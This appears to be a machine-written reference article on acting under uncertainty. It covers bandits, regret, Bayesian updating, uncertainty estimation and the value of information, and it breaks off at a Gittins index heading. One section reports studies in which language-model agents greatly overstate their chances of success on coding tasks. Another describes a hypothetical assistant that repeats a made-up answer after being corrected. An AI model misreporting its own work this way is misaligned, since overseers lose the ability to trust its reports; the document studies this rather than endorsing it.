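# Acting under uncertainty when an agent can learn only by acting

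## What it means to learn only by acting

An agent that learns from experience sees the result of each action it takes, but never what would have followed from the actions it passed over. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied this difficulty since the 1930s as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the original application as the design of ethical medical trials, in which doctors want useful data about a drug while harming as few patients as possible. The difficulty is also central to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) describes as learning what to do to maximise a numerical reward, without being told which actions to take.

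In a simple example, an agent chooses between two actions each round. The known action gives a reward of 0.5 every round. The new action gives either 1 every round, with probability 0.3, or 0 every round. The agent can find out which only by trying the new action, and one trial is enough. The known action gives 0.5 in both cases, so after a thousand rounds of it the probability is still exactly 0.3. This example is original to this reference, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and later sections recalculate it as they add complications.

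*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses a harder version of the two-action example in a proof. The action "up" always pays 1/2. The action "down" pays 0, but in one of two possible environments, a long enough unbroken run of "down" makes every later use of it pay 1. An agent that tries "down" only occasionally gets the same results in both environments and cannot tell them apart, a difficulty absent from the simpler example.

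### The agent and its environment

An agent is anything that repeatedly picks an action, receives a result, and picks again. The environment is whatever returns the result, and it can include other parts of the same machine. Sutton and Barto point out that for a program that monitors a robot's battery, the environment includes the rest of the robot. Each result consists of an observation, which is what the agent can perceive, and a reward, which is a number that scores the round. The history is the record of all actions and results so far. A model is one hypothesis about which results follow from which actions. The two-action example has two models, one for each thing the new action might turn out to be.

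A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every possible history. Because its input is the whole history, a policy can stay fixed while the behaviour it produces changes with experience. "Take the new action once, keep taking it if it gives a reward of 1, and otherwise go back to the known one" is a single policy, fully specified before the first round. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate this with a function that behaves one way on histories of fewer than 100 rounds and another way on longer ones.

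Comparing policies takes one number for each. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less each later round counts than the one before it. The value of a policy is then the normalised discounted sum of its expected rewards:

V = (1 − γ) × (E[r₁] + γ E[r₂] + γ² E[r₃] + …)

Here E[r₁] is the expected reward in the first round, E[r₂] in the second, and so on. The factor (1 − γ) puts the policy's value on the same scale as a single reward. A policy that earns 0.5 every round has value 0.5 whether γ is 0.9 or 0.99, but without the factor its value would be 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99.

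Always taking the known action therefore has value 0.5. Always taking the new action has value 1 under one model and 0 under the other. The agent gives these models probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, so the expected value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. Whether trying the new action once is better than both depends on γ.

The discount factor also determines how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.9, the first 22 rounds carry about 90 per cent of the total weight; at γ = 0.99, it takes 230 rounds. Lattimore and Hutter allow other discount schedules, including ones under which the agent looks further ahead as it ages, which they think is roughly how humans behave.

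### What the agent gets to see

A weather forecaster finds out whether it rained whatever she predicted, so each day she can score every forecast she might have made. Bandit researchers call this full feedback. Slivkins gives the example of an investor who buys one stock each morning and can see in the evening how all the others did.

The agent in the two-action example gets only bandit feedback, which is the result of the action it took. The same is true of a news website that shows a visitor one headline and learns nothing about the headlines it didn't show. Other agents can also learn about some of the actions they didn't take. A shop that sells a song at one price can infer that the same customer would have bought it at any lower price, but not whether the customer would have bought it at a higher one.

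Sutton and Barto distinguish instructive feedback, which gives the correct action whatever the learner did, from evaluative feedback, which shows how good the chosen action was but not whether it was the best or the worst available. In their account, a learner with evaluative feedback therefore has to search actively for good behaviour.

Follow the Leader, a rule that always takes the action with the best average so far, does worse with bandit feedback than with full feedback. *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) states that with full feedback, the rule's total shortfall against the best action stays below a fixed bound however long it runs. With bandit feedback, the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds, although other algorithms hold it to logarithmic growth.

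In the two-action example, an agent that could see both payments each round would learn what the new action pays after one round, so it could not keep choosing the worse action for long. If the agent sees only the payment for the action it takes, and ranks the untried action by its expected payment of 0.3, it takes the known action forever. If the new action is the good one, the agent earns 0.5 less than it could every round and never gets evidence of its mistake.

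Sutton and Barto measured something similar with noisy rewards. They generated 2,000 random bandit problems with ten actions each and ran a rule that always took the action with the highest average reward so far. Over 1,000 rounds, its reward levelled off at about 1 per round, compared with a possible 1.55 or so, and it found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, the first samples of the best action had given low rewards, and the rule never went back to it. So with bandit feedback, an agent can miss the best action even after trying every action once, if one trial is not enough to judge an action.

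A learner that has only records of someone else's actions may have a great many results without taking any risks itself, but it cannot add to them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the task as answering "what if" questions, because the goal is to find a policy that acts differently, and presumably better, than the records show. The records contain no results for actions that nobody took in a given situation.

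Records can also mislead about actions that people did take. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the example of a coach studying when players shoot and when they score. The coach cannot see a player's health, which affects both the decision to shoot and the chance of scoring. The coach may then credit shooting with success that came from the health of the players who chose to shoot.

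The two-action example shows how large this error can be. Suppose the records cover many separate decisions, each with its own new action, and that three in ten of the new actions return 1 and the rest return 0. Suppose also that the people deciding could read a label that the records omit, and took a new action only when the label showed it would return 1. Every recorded trial of a new action then returned 1, so a learner that takes the records at face value expects 1 from the next one. Without the label, it should expect 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 it would give up by taking the new action.

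Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own actions avoids this problem because it has access to the causes of its own choices. That seems right for a program whose choices depend only on its recorded history and a random number generator. The argument would fail for an agent that based its choices on a signal but left that signal out of the data it learned from. They also allow that some records are safe to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo first trained on games by human masters, and because both players in Go see the whole board, no hidden information influenced the masters' moves.

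Even an agent with its own experience to draw on has difficulty judging what would have happened if it had acted differently. An athlete who has often shot and often passed can estimate how well a pass would do in a given situation. It is harder to tell whether a pass would have worked on the occasion when the shot missed, because the miss is evidence about that occasion. Schulte and Poupart show that answering such hindsight questions requires a causal model as well as observed frequencies.

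### Regret depends on the comparison

Regret is the reward an agent loses relative to a stated standard, usually the best fixed action in hindsight. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) compares the learner's total reward with the largest total that any single action would have earned over all the rounds.

In 100 rounds of the two-action example, without discounting, an agent that tries the new action once, gets 0, and returns to the known action earns 49.5. The known action alone would have earned 50, so the agent's regret is 0.5. An agent that never tries the new action earns 50. Its regret is 0 if the new action pays 0, and 50 if the new action pays 1. The agent cannot tell from its history which is true, so under bandit feedback an agent may be unable to calculate its own regret. Regret is a measure for someone who can see the whole table of payments, or for use in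 a proof that covers every possible table.

An agent's regret depends on the standard used to measure it. Suppose an agent can choose between two fair coins that each pay 1 on heads. Over ten rounds it sticks with one coin and collects 4, while the other would have paid 7. Its regret is 3 when measured against the payments that came up. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) measures regret against expected rewards, which makes it 0 here because the coins were equally good and the agent was merely unlucky.

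A more serious problem arises when the environment reacts to the agent. The usual definition keeps the environment's behaviour as it was and swaps in a different action round by round. This does no harm with slot machines, which pay the same whatever the gambler did before. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, construct an environment where it goes badly wrong. (An "adversary" in this literature is an environment that may respond in any way at all.)

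In this construction, a player who opens with a particular action y loses 1 in every later round whatever it does, while a player who opens with any other action loses nothing. After opening with y, choosing differently in any later round would not change the loss, so the player's standard regret is zero, even though a different first action would have avoided the loss.

Arora and colleagues call the comparison with that other course policy regret. It is the player's loss minus the loss it would have suffered had it followed the alternative throughout, with the environment responding to the alternative. They prove that no player can keep policy regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds against every adaptive adversary. They also point out that an algorithm can achieve low standard regret by causing the environment to assign the same high loss to every action. The alternatives then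 look bad too, and the algorithm learns nothing about choosing well.

The result is better when the environment has a short memory, meaning that it responds only to the last few actions. The agent can then repeat each action in a block longer than that memory, so that most of the block shows the settled response. For ordinary bandits with T rounds, this keeps policy regret on the order of T^(2/3), so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies the same definition to opponents who adapt to a learner's recent policies, and likewise rejects the standard measure as inadequate for them.

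Low regret therefore means little unless we know what the agent's reward is compared with. This problem does not arise in the basic two-action example, because trying the new action does not change the reward from either action afterwards.

### Learning agents and learned agents

A learning agent changes what it does as results come in. A learned agent is one whose way of choosing came from training rather than from a rule written by a programmer. An agent can be either one without being the other. For example, a hand-written bandit algorithm learns from its results even though no training produced it, while a network trained to give the same response regardless of its history is a learned agent that does not learn.

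Wang and colleagues built a system that is both. They trained a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from step to step, on a long series of two-action bandits. Each action gave a reward of 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise, and the researchers drew new probabilities between 0 and 1 for each bandit. In each round, the network received its last action, its last reward and the round number. After 20,000 bandits of 100 rounds each, the researchers froze the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and gave it 300 new bandits.

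The frozen network kept learning within each new bandit. Its regret was lower than that of two standard hand-designed methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher than that of the Gittins index, the optimal benchmark for the task. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, performance fell to chance, which is good evidence that the network was using results rather than repeating fixed behavior learned in training. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the published curves average the five best of 100 training settings. The researchers chose those five using half of the test bandits and plotted results from the other half.

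*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the training an outer loop and the learning inside each task an inner loop. In the inner loop, the frozen network is a fixed policy, as defined earlier, whose input is the history. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) notes that if the parameters do not change, any adjustment must come from how the network processes the new context.

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers later work on such systems, which improve at a new task as its history accumulates. How much they learn is not always clear. Early systems did well only on tasks similar to their training tasks, and one hypothesis is that the network identified which training task the new one resembled and acted as if it were doing that task. The survey cites 2023 work as evidence against this hypothesis. In that work, trained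 agents handled bandits built to defeat the policies that were best in training, with regret close to that of standard algorithms. The survey lists as an open problem why the newer systems generalise better.

In the two-action example, a programmer can write the figure 0.3 into a learning agent. A learned agent may merely act as if it believed that figure, because three in ten new actions succeeded during training. If the proportion is different after training, the outdated number does not appear in any line of code.

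### What the simple case takes for granted

The two-action example rests on three assumptions that later sections remove.

It assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. A disappointing trial forfeits one round's 0.5, and the known action remains available. Much of reinforcement learning theory makes a general version of this assumption, called ergodicity, under which some policy leads from any state to any other. Cohen and colleagues object that algorithms built on ergodicity may fail catastrophically in real environments, because the assumption rules out catastrophes.

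This reasoning assumes that one of the agent's models is true. The agent considers only two possibilities, that the new action gives a reward of 1 every round or that it gives 0 every round. If the action actually gave 0 for fifty rounds and 1 from then on, a single trial would make the agent certain of something false. Cohen and colleagues weaken this assumption considerably by letting their agent consider every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

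It also assumes that the evaluator, whatever the agent uses to score results, stays fixed. In Sutton and Barto's account, the reward signal comes from the environment and defines which events are good and bad for the agent. In the example, a payment of 1 counts for twice as much as a payment of 0.5 on every round, including those after the agent has tried the new action.

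## How to represent uncertainty about what an action will do

In the two-action example, the agent expects a payment of 0.3 from the new action. That average alone does not show whether the action is worth trying. If the new action instead paid 1 with a known probability of 0.3 each round, and 0 otherwise, the agent would still expect 0.3. But it would have no reason to try the action, because the known action pays more and no result could teach the agent anything useful.

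*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses two coins to illustrate the difference between marginal predictions, which are about a single toss, and joint predictions, which are about several tosses together. One coin is fair. The other always lands the same way up, but the agent doesn't know which way and thinks heads and tails equally likely. The chance of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both coins, so marginal predictions can't distinguish them. Joint predictions can, because the probability of two heads in a row is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the other.

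If heads pays 1 and tails pays 0, ten tosses of the fair coin pay 5 on average. An agent that starts with the unknown coin expects 0.5 from the first toss. After that, it either keeps tossing a coin that always pays 1 or goes back to the fair coin, so it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 from each of the other nine tosses, and 7.25 in total. Both coins have the same mean, but only the unknown coin is worth investigating.

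Two agents can make the same prediction about one coin toss but different joint predictions about several, and the gap grows with the number of tosses. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) compares two agents that both give tails a probability of 1/3 on the next toss. One thinks the coin lands tails a third of the time, and the other thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it always lands tails. The first agent gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it a probability of 1 in 3.

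### Chance, ignorance and wrong models

Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the result, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that evidence could reduce. The agent's uncertainty about the fair coin is all aleatoric, and its uncertainty about the unknown coin is all epistemic. An average can also hide the possibility that all of the agent's models are wrong.

Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 in odd-numbered rounds and 0 in even-numbered ones. An agent that considers only "always 1" and "always 0" sees a result in the second round that it had ruled out. An agent that treats the action as a coin with some unknown bias never sees a result it had ruled out, and it becomes increasingly confident that the coin is fair. It could average 0.75 per round by alternating between this action and one that always gives 0.5, but more data will not lead it to that policy. One response is to use a set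 of probabilities and choose the policy that does best in the worst case, which the section on hedging covers.

Researchers disagree about how to classify this kind of error. *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in language-model agents, describes one school that calls the error aleatoric, because no amount of data removes it while the agent keeps the same set of models, and another that does not, because a better set of models would remove it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the quantities that researchers use them for. It also points out that an action can be the best one under an agent's beliefs however badly those beliefs match reality.

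Even ordinary ignorance may not shrink with more data if the data come from the wrong setting. Young (2026) proves this with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training data come from one setting, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second setting, the label equals a hidden bit. No amount of data from the first setting helps identify the bit, but one observation from the second reveals it.

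The agent in the two-action example is in this position as long as it takes only the known action. Young therefore argues that a system that reports its epistemic uncertainty as one number mixes up two recommendations, to collect more data and to collect different data. For an agent, collecting different data usually means taking a different action.

### Priors, updates and mixtures

A Bayesian agent represents this uncertainty by giving each model a probability. Its probabilities before it sees any results are called the prior. After each result, the agent multiplies each model's probability by the probability of that result under the model, then rescales the products to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. To predict the next result, it averages the models' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. This average is called a mixture.

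In the two-action example, one trial settles the matter, so a noisier version shows the steps better. Suppose a good new action pays 1 with probability 0.8 each round, and a bad one pays 1 with probability 0.2. The prior probability that the action is good is again 0.3. The mixture prediction for the first trial is:

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

If the trial pays 1, the probability that the action is good rises to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63, and the prediction for the next trial rises to 0.58. If the trial pays 0, the probability falls to 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10, and the prediction falls to 0.26. Weighted by the probability of each result, these two predictions average 0.38, the same as before the trial. The trial may be useful because it will change the agent's prediction, even though the expected change is zero.

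The same procedure works for much larger sets of models. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) studies agents whose models form a countable class, meaning that the models can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The paper assumes that the true environment belongs to the class. A Bayesian agent never comes to believe a model that it left out, because updating cannot raise a probability of zero.

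### How much one more trial teaches

Often the agent must consider every success rate from 0 to 1, rather than just two candidates. A convenient prior for this case is the Beta distribution, with parameters a and b. Beta(1, 1) treats all success rates as equally likely. Each success adds 1 to a, each failure adds 1 to b, and the agent's predicted probability of success on the next trial is a / (a + b).

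The table follows an agent through four trials. The last column gives the information about the success rate that the agent expects from its next trial, in nats. (A nat is a unit based on natural logarithms, and the result of a fair coin toss carries 0.693 of them.)

| Results so far | Posterior | Prediction | Standard deviation of the success rate | Expected information from the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
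| none | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1 | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 1, 1 | Beta(3, 1) | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 1, 1, 0 | Beta(3, 2) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | Beta(4, 2) | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The failure on the third trial made the agent slightly less sure of the success rate, so a surprising result can widen a posterior.

The expected information is the agent's uncertainty about the next result minus the average uncertainty that would remain if it knew the success rate. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* gives the general formula, with entropy as the measure of uncertainty. For the fair coin, the expected information is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0, because knowing the success rate does not help predict the toss. For the coin that always lands the same way, it is 0.693 − 0 = 0.693.

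With the Beta posterior, the information the agent expects from its next trial after n trials is roughly 1 / (2(n + 3)), so for large n it falls in proportion to 1/n. It is 0.040 nats after ten trials with five successes, and 0.0049 nats after a hundred trials with fifty successes, about a fortieth of what the agent expected from its first trial. The expected information falls because it depends on the variance of the success rate, which shrinks at the same rate as results accumulate.

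An agent can gain many nats of information that don't help it choose an action. If it can always get 0.5 elsewhere, learning whether a new action succeeds 10 or 20 per cent of the time is of no use to it, although it may gain a good deal of information. For this reason, the same paper measures uncertainty by the loss an agent expects in the decision at hand when it acts as well as its beliefs allow. This measure is the variance if the agent must guess a number and its loss is the squared error, and the entropy if it must state probabilities and its loss is logarithmic.

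### Approximating a posterior with neural networks

A neural network can have billions of weights, so computing an exact posterior over them is infeasible. A common substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately from different random weights. The designer treats differences between their predictions as a sign of ignorance. Bootstrapping adds variety by training each network on a different random resample of the data. Dropout, which takes less computation, uses one network and switches off random parts of it for each prediction.

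*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) explains why a single ordinary network is not enough. If the network gives probability 0.5 to "rabbit" and 0.5 to "duck" for a drawing, people may be split over the drawing, or the network may need more training data, and the probabilities don't show which. The paper proves that a system with small error on single predictions can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, but that small error on joint predictions is enough for nearly optimal decisions.

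Popular methods do not always make good joint predictions. Osband and colleagues generated random classification problems and scored each method by how far its predictions were from the true probabilities. On single predictions, every method they tried scored about the same as one well-tuned network. On joint predictions for ten inputs, the error was 1.37 for the single network, 1.36 for a plain ensemble and 1.35 for dropout. The ensemble's error fell to about 1.02 when the researchers added a fixed random function to each network. Training cannot change these functions, so the networks' predictions differ at first and converge only where the data force them to.

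These problems were small and artificial, with two-dimensional inputs. In a bandit task, performance at choosing actions correlated strongly with the quality of joint predictions but not significantly with the quality of single predictions.

Young shows that an ensemble can underestimate epistemic uncertainty because its training worked. In a noisy version of his hidden-bit problem, the label in the second setting matches the bit 90 per cent of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats, and no amount of data from the first setting reduces it. But the best prediction without knowing the bit is 0.5, and each network learned to give that answer, so the disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats over training. An ensemble like this would show almost no epistemic uncertainty about the unknown coin.

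The opposite failure occurs when many different networks fit the same data. Young proves for a simple linear case that the networks' disagreement then depends on how widely their starting weights varied, which the designer chose. He accepts that an ensemble can give real samples from a posterior if the starting weights come from the prior and training keeps the networks tied to it, so his result is a warning about ensembles as people commonly train them.

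Another way to estimate a language model's uncertainty is to sample several answers to the same question and see how much they vary. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2023 method called semantic entropy, which takes into account that differently worded answers can mean the same thing. Like any marginal prediction, though, sampling doesn't distinguish chance from ignorance. A model that answers "heads" half the time may have learned that the coin is fair or may have no information about it. Sampling also misses mistakes that the model makes every time, since the answers don't vary.

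### What language-model agents report about themselves

A simpler method is to ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour and colleagues did this with three models on 100 software-repair tasks and compared the estimates with the results. A fresh copy of each model reviewed a finished repair and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
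|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates barely separated good repairs from bad ones. This is a more serious problem than a constant overestimate, which a designer could subtract. Given one successful repair and one failed repair, the reviewers rated the successful one higher between 51 and 58 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Estimates made before any work began did slightly better, at 53 to 64 per cent, but with 100 tasks the differences were not statistically significant.

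Asking the reviewer to look for bugs cut overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs by almost the same amount, so simply rescaling the estimates would have worked at least as well. With the other two models, the estimates for bad repairs fell further than those for good ones, which suggests that the reviewer got better at telling them apart, although the sample was too small to be sure.

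The same data give a reason for caution about ensembles of different models. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. All three predicted success too often, so their agreement was poor evidence that a prediction was correct.

*Blind Spots* (2026) asked newer models to predict their success at command-line tasks before taking any action, and all of them were still overconfident. On the easier of two test sets, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated model, and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, the models' predictions fell, but by less than their actual success did.

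A model's internal activity may be a better guide to whether it will succeed than its stated confidence. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success from the internal representations of three fairly small models as they worked on command-line, database and Python tasks. This worked better than methods based on the models' output. The result is encouraging for monitoring an agent from outside, but it doesn't show that the agent itself can use the information when choosing.

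A single probability of success doesn't capture how much an agent can learn from an attempt. An agent that puts its chance of success at 0.5 may face a task that succeeds at random half the time, or one that its method will either always solve or always fail. Only the second case lets the agent learn from one attempt whether to keep using the method.

### Why an agent's own action is not evidence

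A Bayesian agent's history contains its own actions as well as their results. If the agent updates on those actions as if they were observations, it can become confident in things it has no evidence for.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns by watching an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there. The model then has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It picks one at random and, because that choice is now in its history, infers with certainty that the prize is in the box it picked.

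Inferring the prize's location from the expert's choice was sound because the location caused that choice, but it did not cause the model's choice. The agent should treat its own action as an intervention, written do(a), which removes the link between the action and whatever would have caused an expert to take it. Ortega and colleagues write that an agent "cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects." Here, the probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at 0.5 until the agent sees what is inside.

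The records in the first section, where people took a new action only when a label showed it was good, can produce the same delusion. An agent that imitates those people without seeing the label will sometimes take the new action. If it treats its own choice as evidence that the label was good, it expects a payment of 1 instead of 0.3.

If an imitator mistakes its own choices for an expert's, bad results may not correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues simulated a bandit with five actions. The best action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and each of the others does so with probability 0.25. The expert chooses the best action 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Suppose an imitator starts with a probability of 0.2 for each action being the best, picks action 3, and gets no reward. If it counts the pick as an expert's choice, the pick makes action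 3 six times as likely to be the best relative to each alternative, and the failure reduces that only by a factor of three. The probability that action 3 is best therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.33. If the imitator treats the pick as an intervention, only the failure counts as evidence, and the probability correctly falls to 0.08.

In three simulated runs, the imitator made this error. It chose action 3 in 19 of 20 rounds in one run, settled mostly on action 2 in another, and found the best action, action 1, in the third. In the three runs where it treated past actions as interventions, it ended up mostly on action 1. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows why the error persists.

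Language models face this problem because they predict each word from text that includes their own earlier words. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that makes up an answer about the menu, accepts a correction, and then repeats the made-up answer when the customer asks again.

One remedy is a training method called counterfactual teaching. The agent predicts what an expert would do, then takes its own action. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and training penalises the agent for giving that choice a low probability. The history continues with the action the agent took. Across many tasks, the agent learns that its own past actions carry no information about the hidden facts, while the results of those actions do. Ordinary training on what happened is enough for learning to predict the results.

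The method needs an expert who can answer during training. Recorded demonstrations are not a substitute, because they don't show what the expert would have done once the agent departs from the recording. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem. They also say the delusion can be negligible where observations quickly reveal the hidden facts. In the two-box example, it would not arise if the agent could see through the lids.

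### Why the best-looking action tends to disappoint

An agent can estimate each action's value without bias and still be too optimistic about the action it chooses. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the highest estimate, which the agent picks, tends to be one that is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54, so an agent that chooses the action with the highest estimate expects about 1.54 on average and gets 0. The overestimate grows with the number of actions, from 0.85 with three to about 2 with thirty, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports.

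The effect is smaller when one action is much better than the others, because the agent then usually chooses it for good reason. But it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. In 2007 they corrected an error in their simulation of three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the estimation error, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first published. The agent picks the best option 73 per cent of the time in that case, even though its estimate for the option it picks is too high on average.

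Their solution is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. If the true values of the actions vary around a mean m with variance τ², and an estimate V has error variance σ², the corrected estimate is:

m + w(V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

For the ten worthless actions, τ² is 0, so w is also 0, and an agent that knew this would correct every estimate to 0. If the true values instead vary with a standard deviation of 1, then w is 1/2. The highest raw estimate then averages 2.18 and the corrected one averages 1.09, which is also the average true value of the chosen action.

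When all the estimates are equally reliable and the actions share a prior, the correction lowers the agent's expectations without changing its choice. The correction can change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. For example, suppose two actions share a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The first has an estimate of 3 with error variance 4, and the second has an estimate of 2 with error variance 0.25. The corrected estimates are 0.6 and 1.6, so the second action is the better choice.

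The correction works well only if the prior is accurate. If the agent assumes that true values vary with a standard deviation of 1 when all ten actions have a true value of zero, it still expects 0.77 from its choice. Readers of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* raised this objection, and one suggested a hierarchical model, which estimates the spread of true values from the whole group of actions. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, describes Smith and Winkler's own analysis as hierarchical. A hierarchical model helps when there are many comparable actions, but much less with an action unlike any the agent has tried.

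Experience also corrects some of a learning agent's errors. When the agent overestimates an action, it takes that action, and the results bring the estimate down. But it may never retry an action it underestimates, as happened in Sutton and Barto's test.

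## When trying an uncertain action is worth its cost

In the two-action example, the new action yields 0.3 on average and the known action yields 0.5, so an agent with one round left should take the known action. Trying the new action lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.2 in that round, but three times in ten the agent then gets 1 instead of 0.5 in every later round, an expected gain of 0.15 per round. Without discounting, the trial is worthwhile if at least two rounds follow it.

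With discounting, the first round has weight 1 − γ and all later rounds together have weight γ. After the trial the agent keeps whichever action is better, and expects 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 per round. So trying the new action once and then keeping the better one has value:

(1 − γ) × 0.3 + γ × 0.65 = 0.3 + 0.35γ

Trying the new action has a higher value than never trying it, which has value 0.5, when γ exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. At γ = 0.9, trying has value 0.615. At γ = 0.5, it has value 0.475, so the agent should not try the new action even though it might be twice as good as the known one.

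If the trial is worth making, the agent should make it at once. Waiting one round at γ = 0.9 lowers the value from 0.615 to about 0.604, because the agent learns nothing from the known action. The trial still fails seven times in ten, leaving the agent with 0.45 instead of 0.5, and three times in ten the agent gets 1.

Noise makes the decision harder. In the noisier version from the previous section, a good new action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and a bad one does so with probability 0.2. At γ = 0.9, the best policy is to use the new action until its failures first outnumber its successes, then return to the known action for good. This policy has value 0.539. An agent that follows it gives up if the first trial fails, and it eventually abandons a good action with probability 1/4. A more patient agent would abandon fewer good actions but lose more reward in the rounds it spent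 on bad ones.

### When information is free

Trying an uncertain action can reduce the agent's reward because the agent must take the action to see its result. If the agent could instead read a label showing whether the new action is good, without losing any reward, its expected reward would be 0.65 in every round, the highest possible under any policy in this example.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. The proof, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out step by step, rests on one inequality:

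Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

Here k is a possible result of the observation, j is an available act, and f(j, k) is the expected utility of act j if the result is k, multiplied by the probability of k. The left side is the agent's expected utility if it observes first and picks the best act for each result, and the right side is its expected utility if it picks one act for all results. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that has observed can still take the act it would have taken without observing. For the label, the left side is 0.65 and the right side is 0.5.

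Knowing a result does not raise the expected reward if the same action is best whatever the result. A label that is right 80 per cent of the time would raise the expected reward of a single round from 0.5 to 0.55. A label that is right 60 per cent of the time would be worthless on its own, because even when the label is "good", the new action is good with probability only 0.39, and the agent should still take the known one.

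Good was answering a question the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years before, about why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Frank Ramsey had already proved much the same result in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), a note that stayed unpublished for decades. Torsell shows that Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, gave a closely related argument in 1931. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the theorem to agents whose evidence is itself uncertain.

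*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, lists the theorem's conditions. The observation must take no money or time and forgo no other opportunities. It must not affect the events on which the success of the acts depends. The agent must maximise expected utility and update its beliefs as a Bayesian would. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a 2021 blog post, gives an example where learning changes what an act is worth. Someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography may reasonably refuse to find out who the villain is, because knowing would spoil the novel.

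Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample uses a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. A glance narrows the hand's position only to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the viewer can't rule out 52 or 54, and so gives probability 2/3 to an even number. If the hand is at an even position, the viewer gives 2/3 to an odd one. Suppose the viewer can pay 60 cents for a bet on "odd" or "even" that returns a dollar if it wins. They would buy the losing bet after every glance, so they do better by not looking.

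The example depends on the contested claim that people can have evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. If the viewer knew that the evidence was "52, 53 or 54", they could work out that the hand was at 53. An agent that stores each observation exactly and knows how its sensor works can do this, so uncertainty about what was observed is less of a problem for a bandit program than for a person glancing at a clock.

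### The Gittins index

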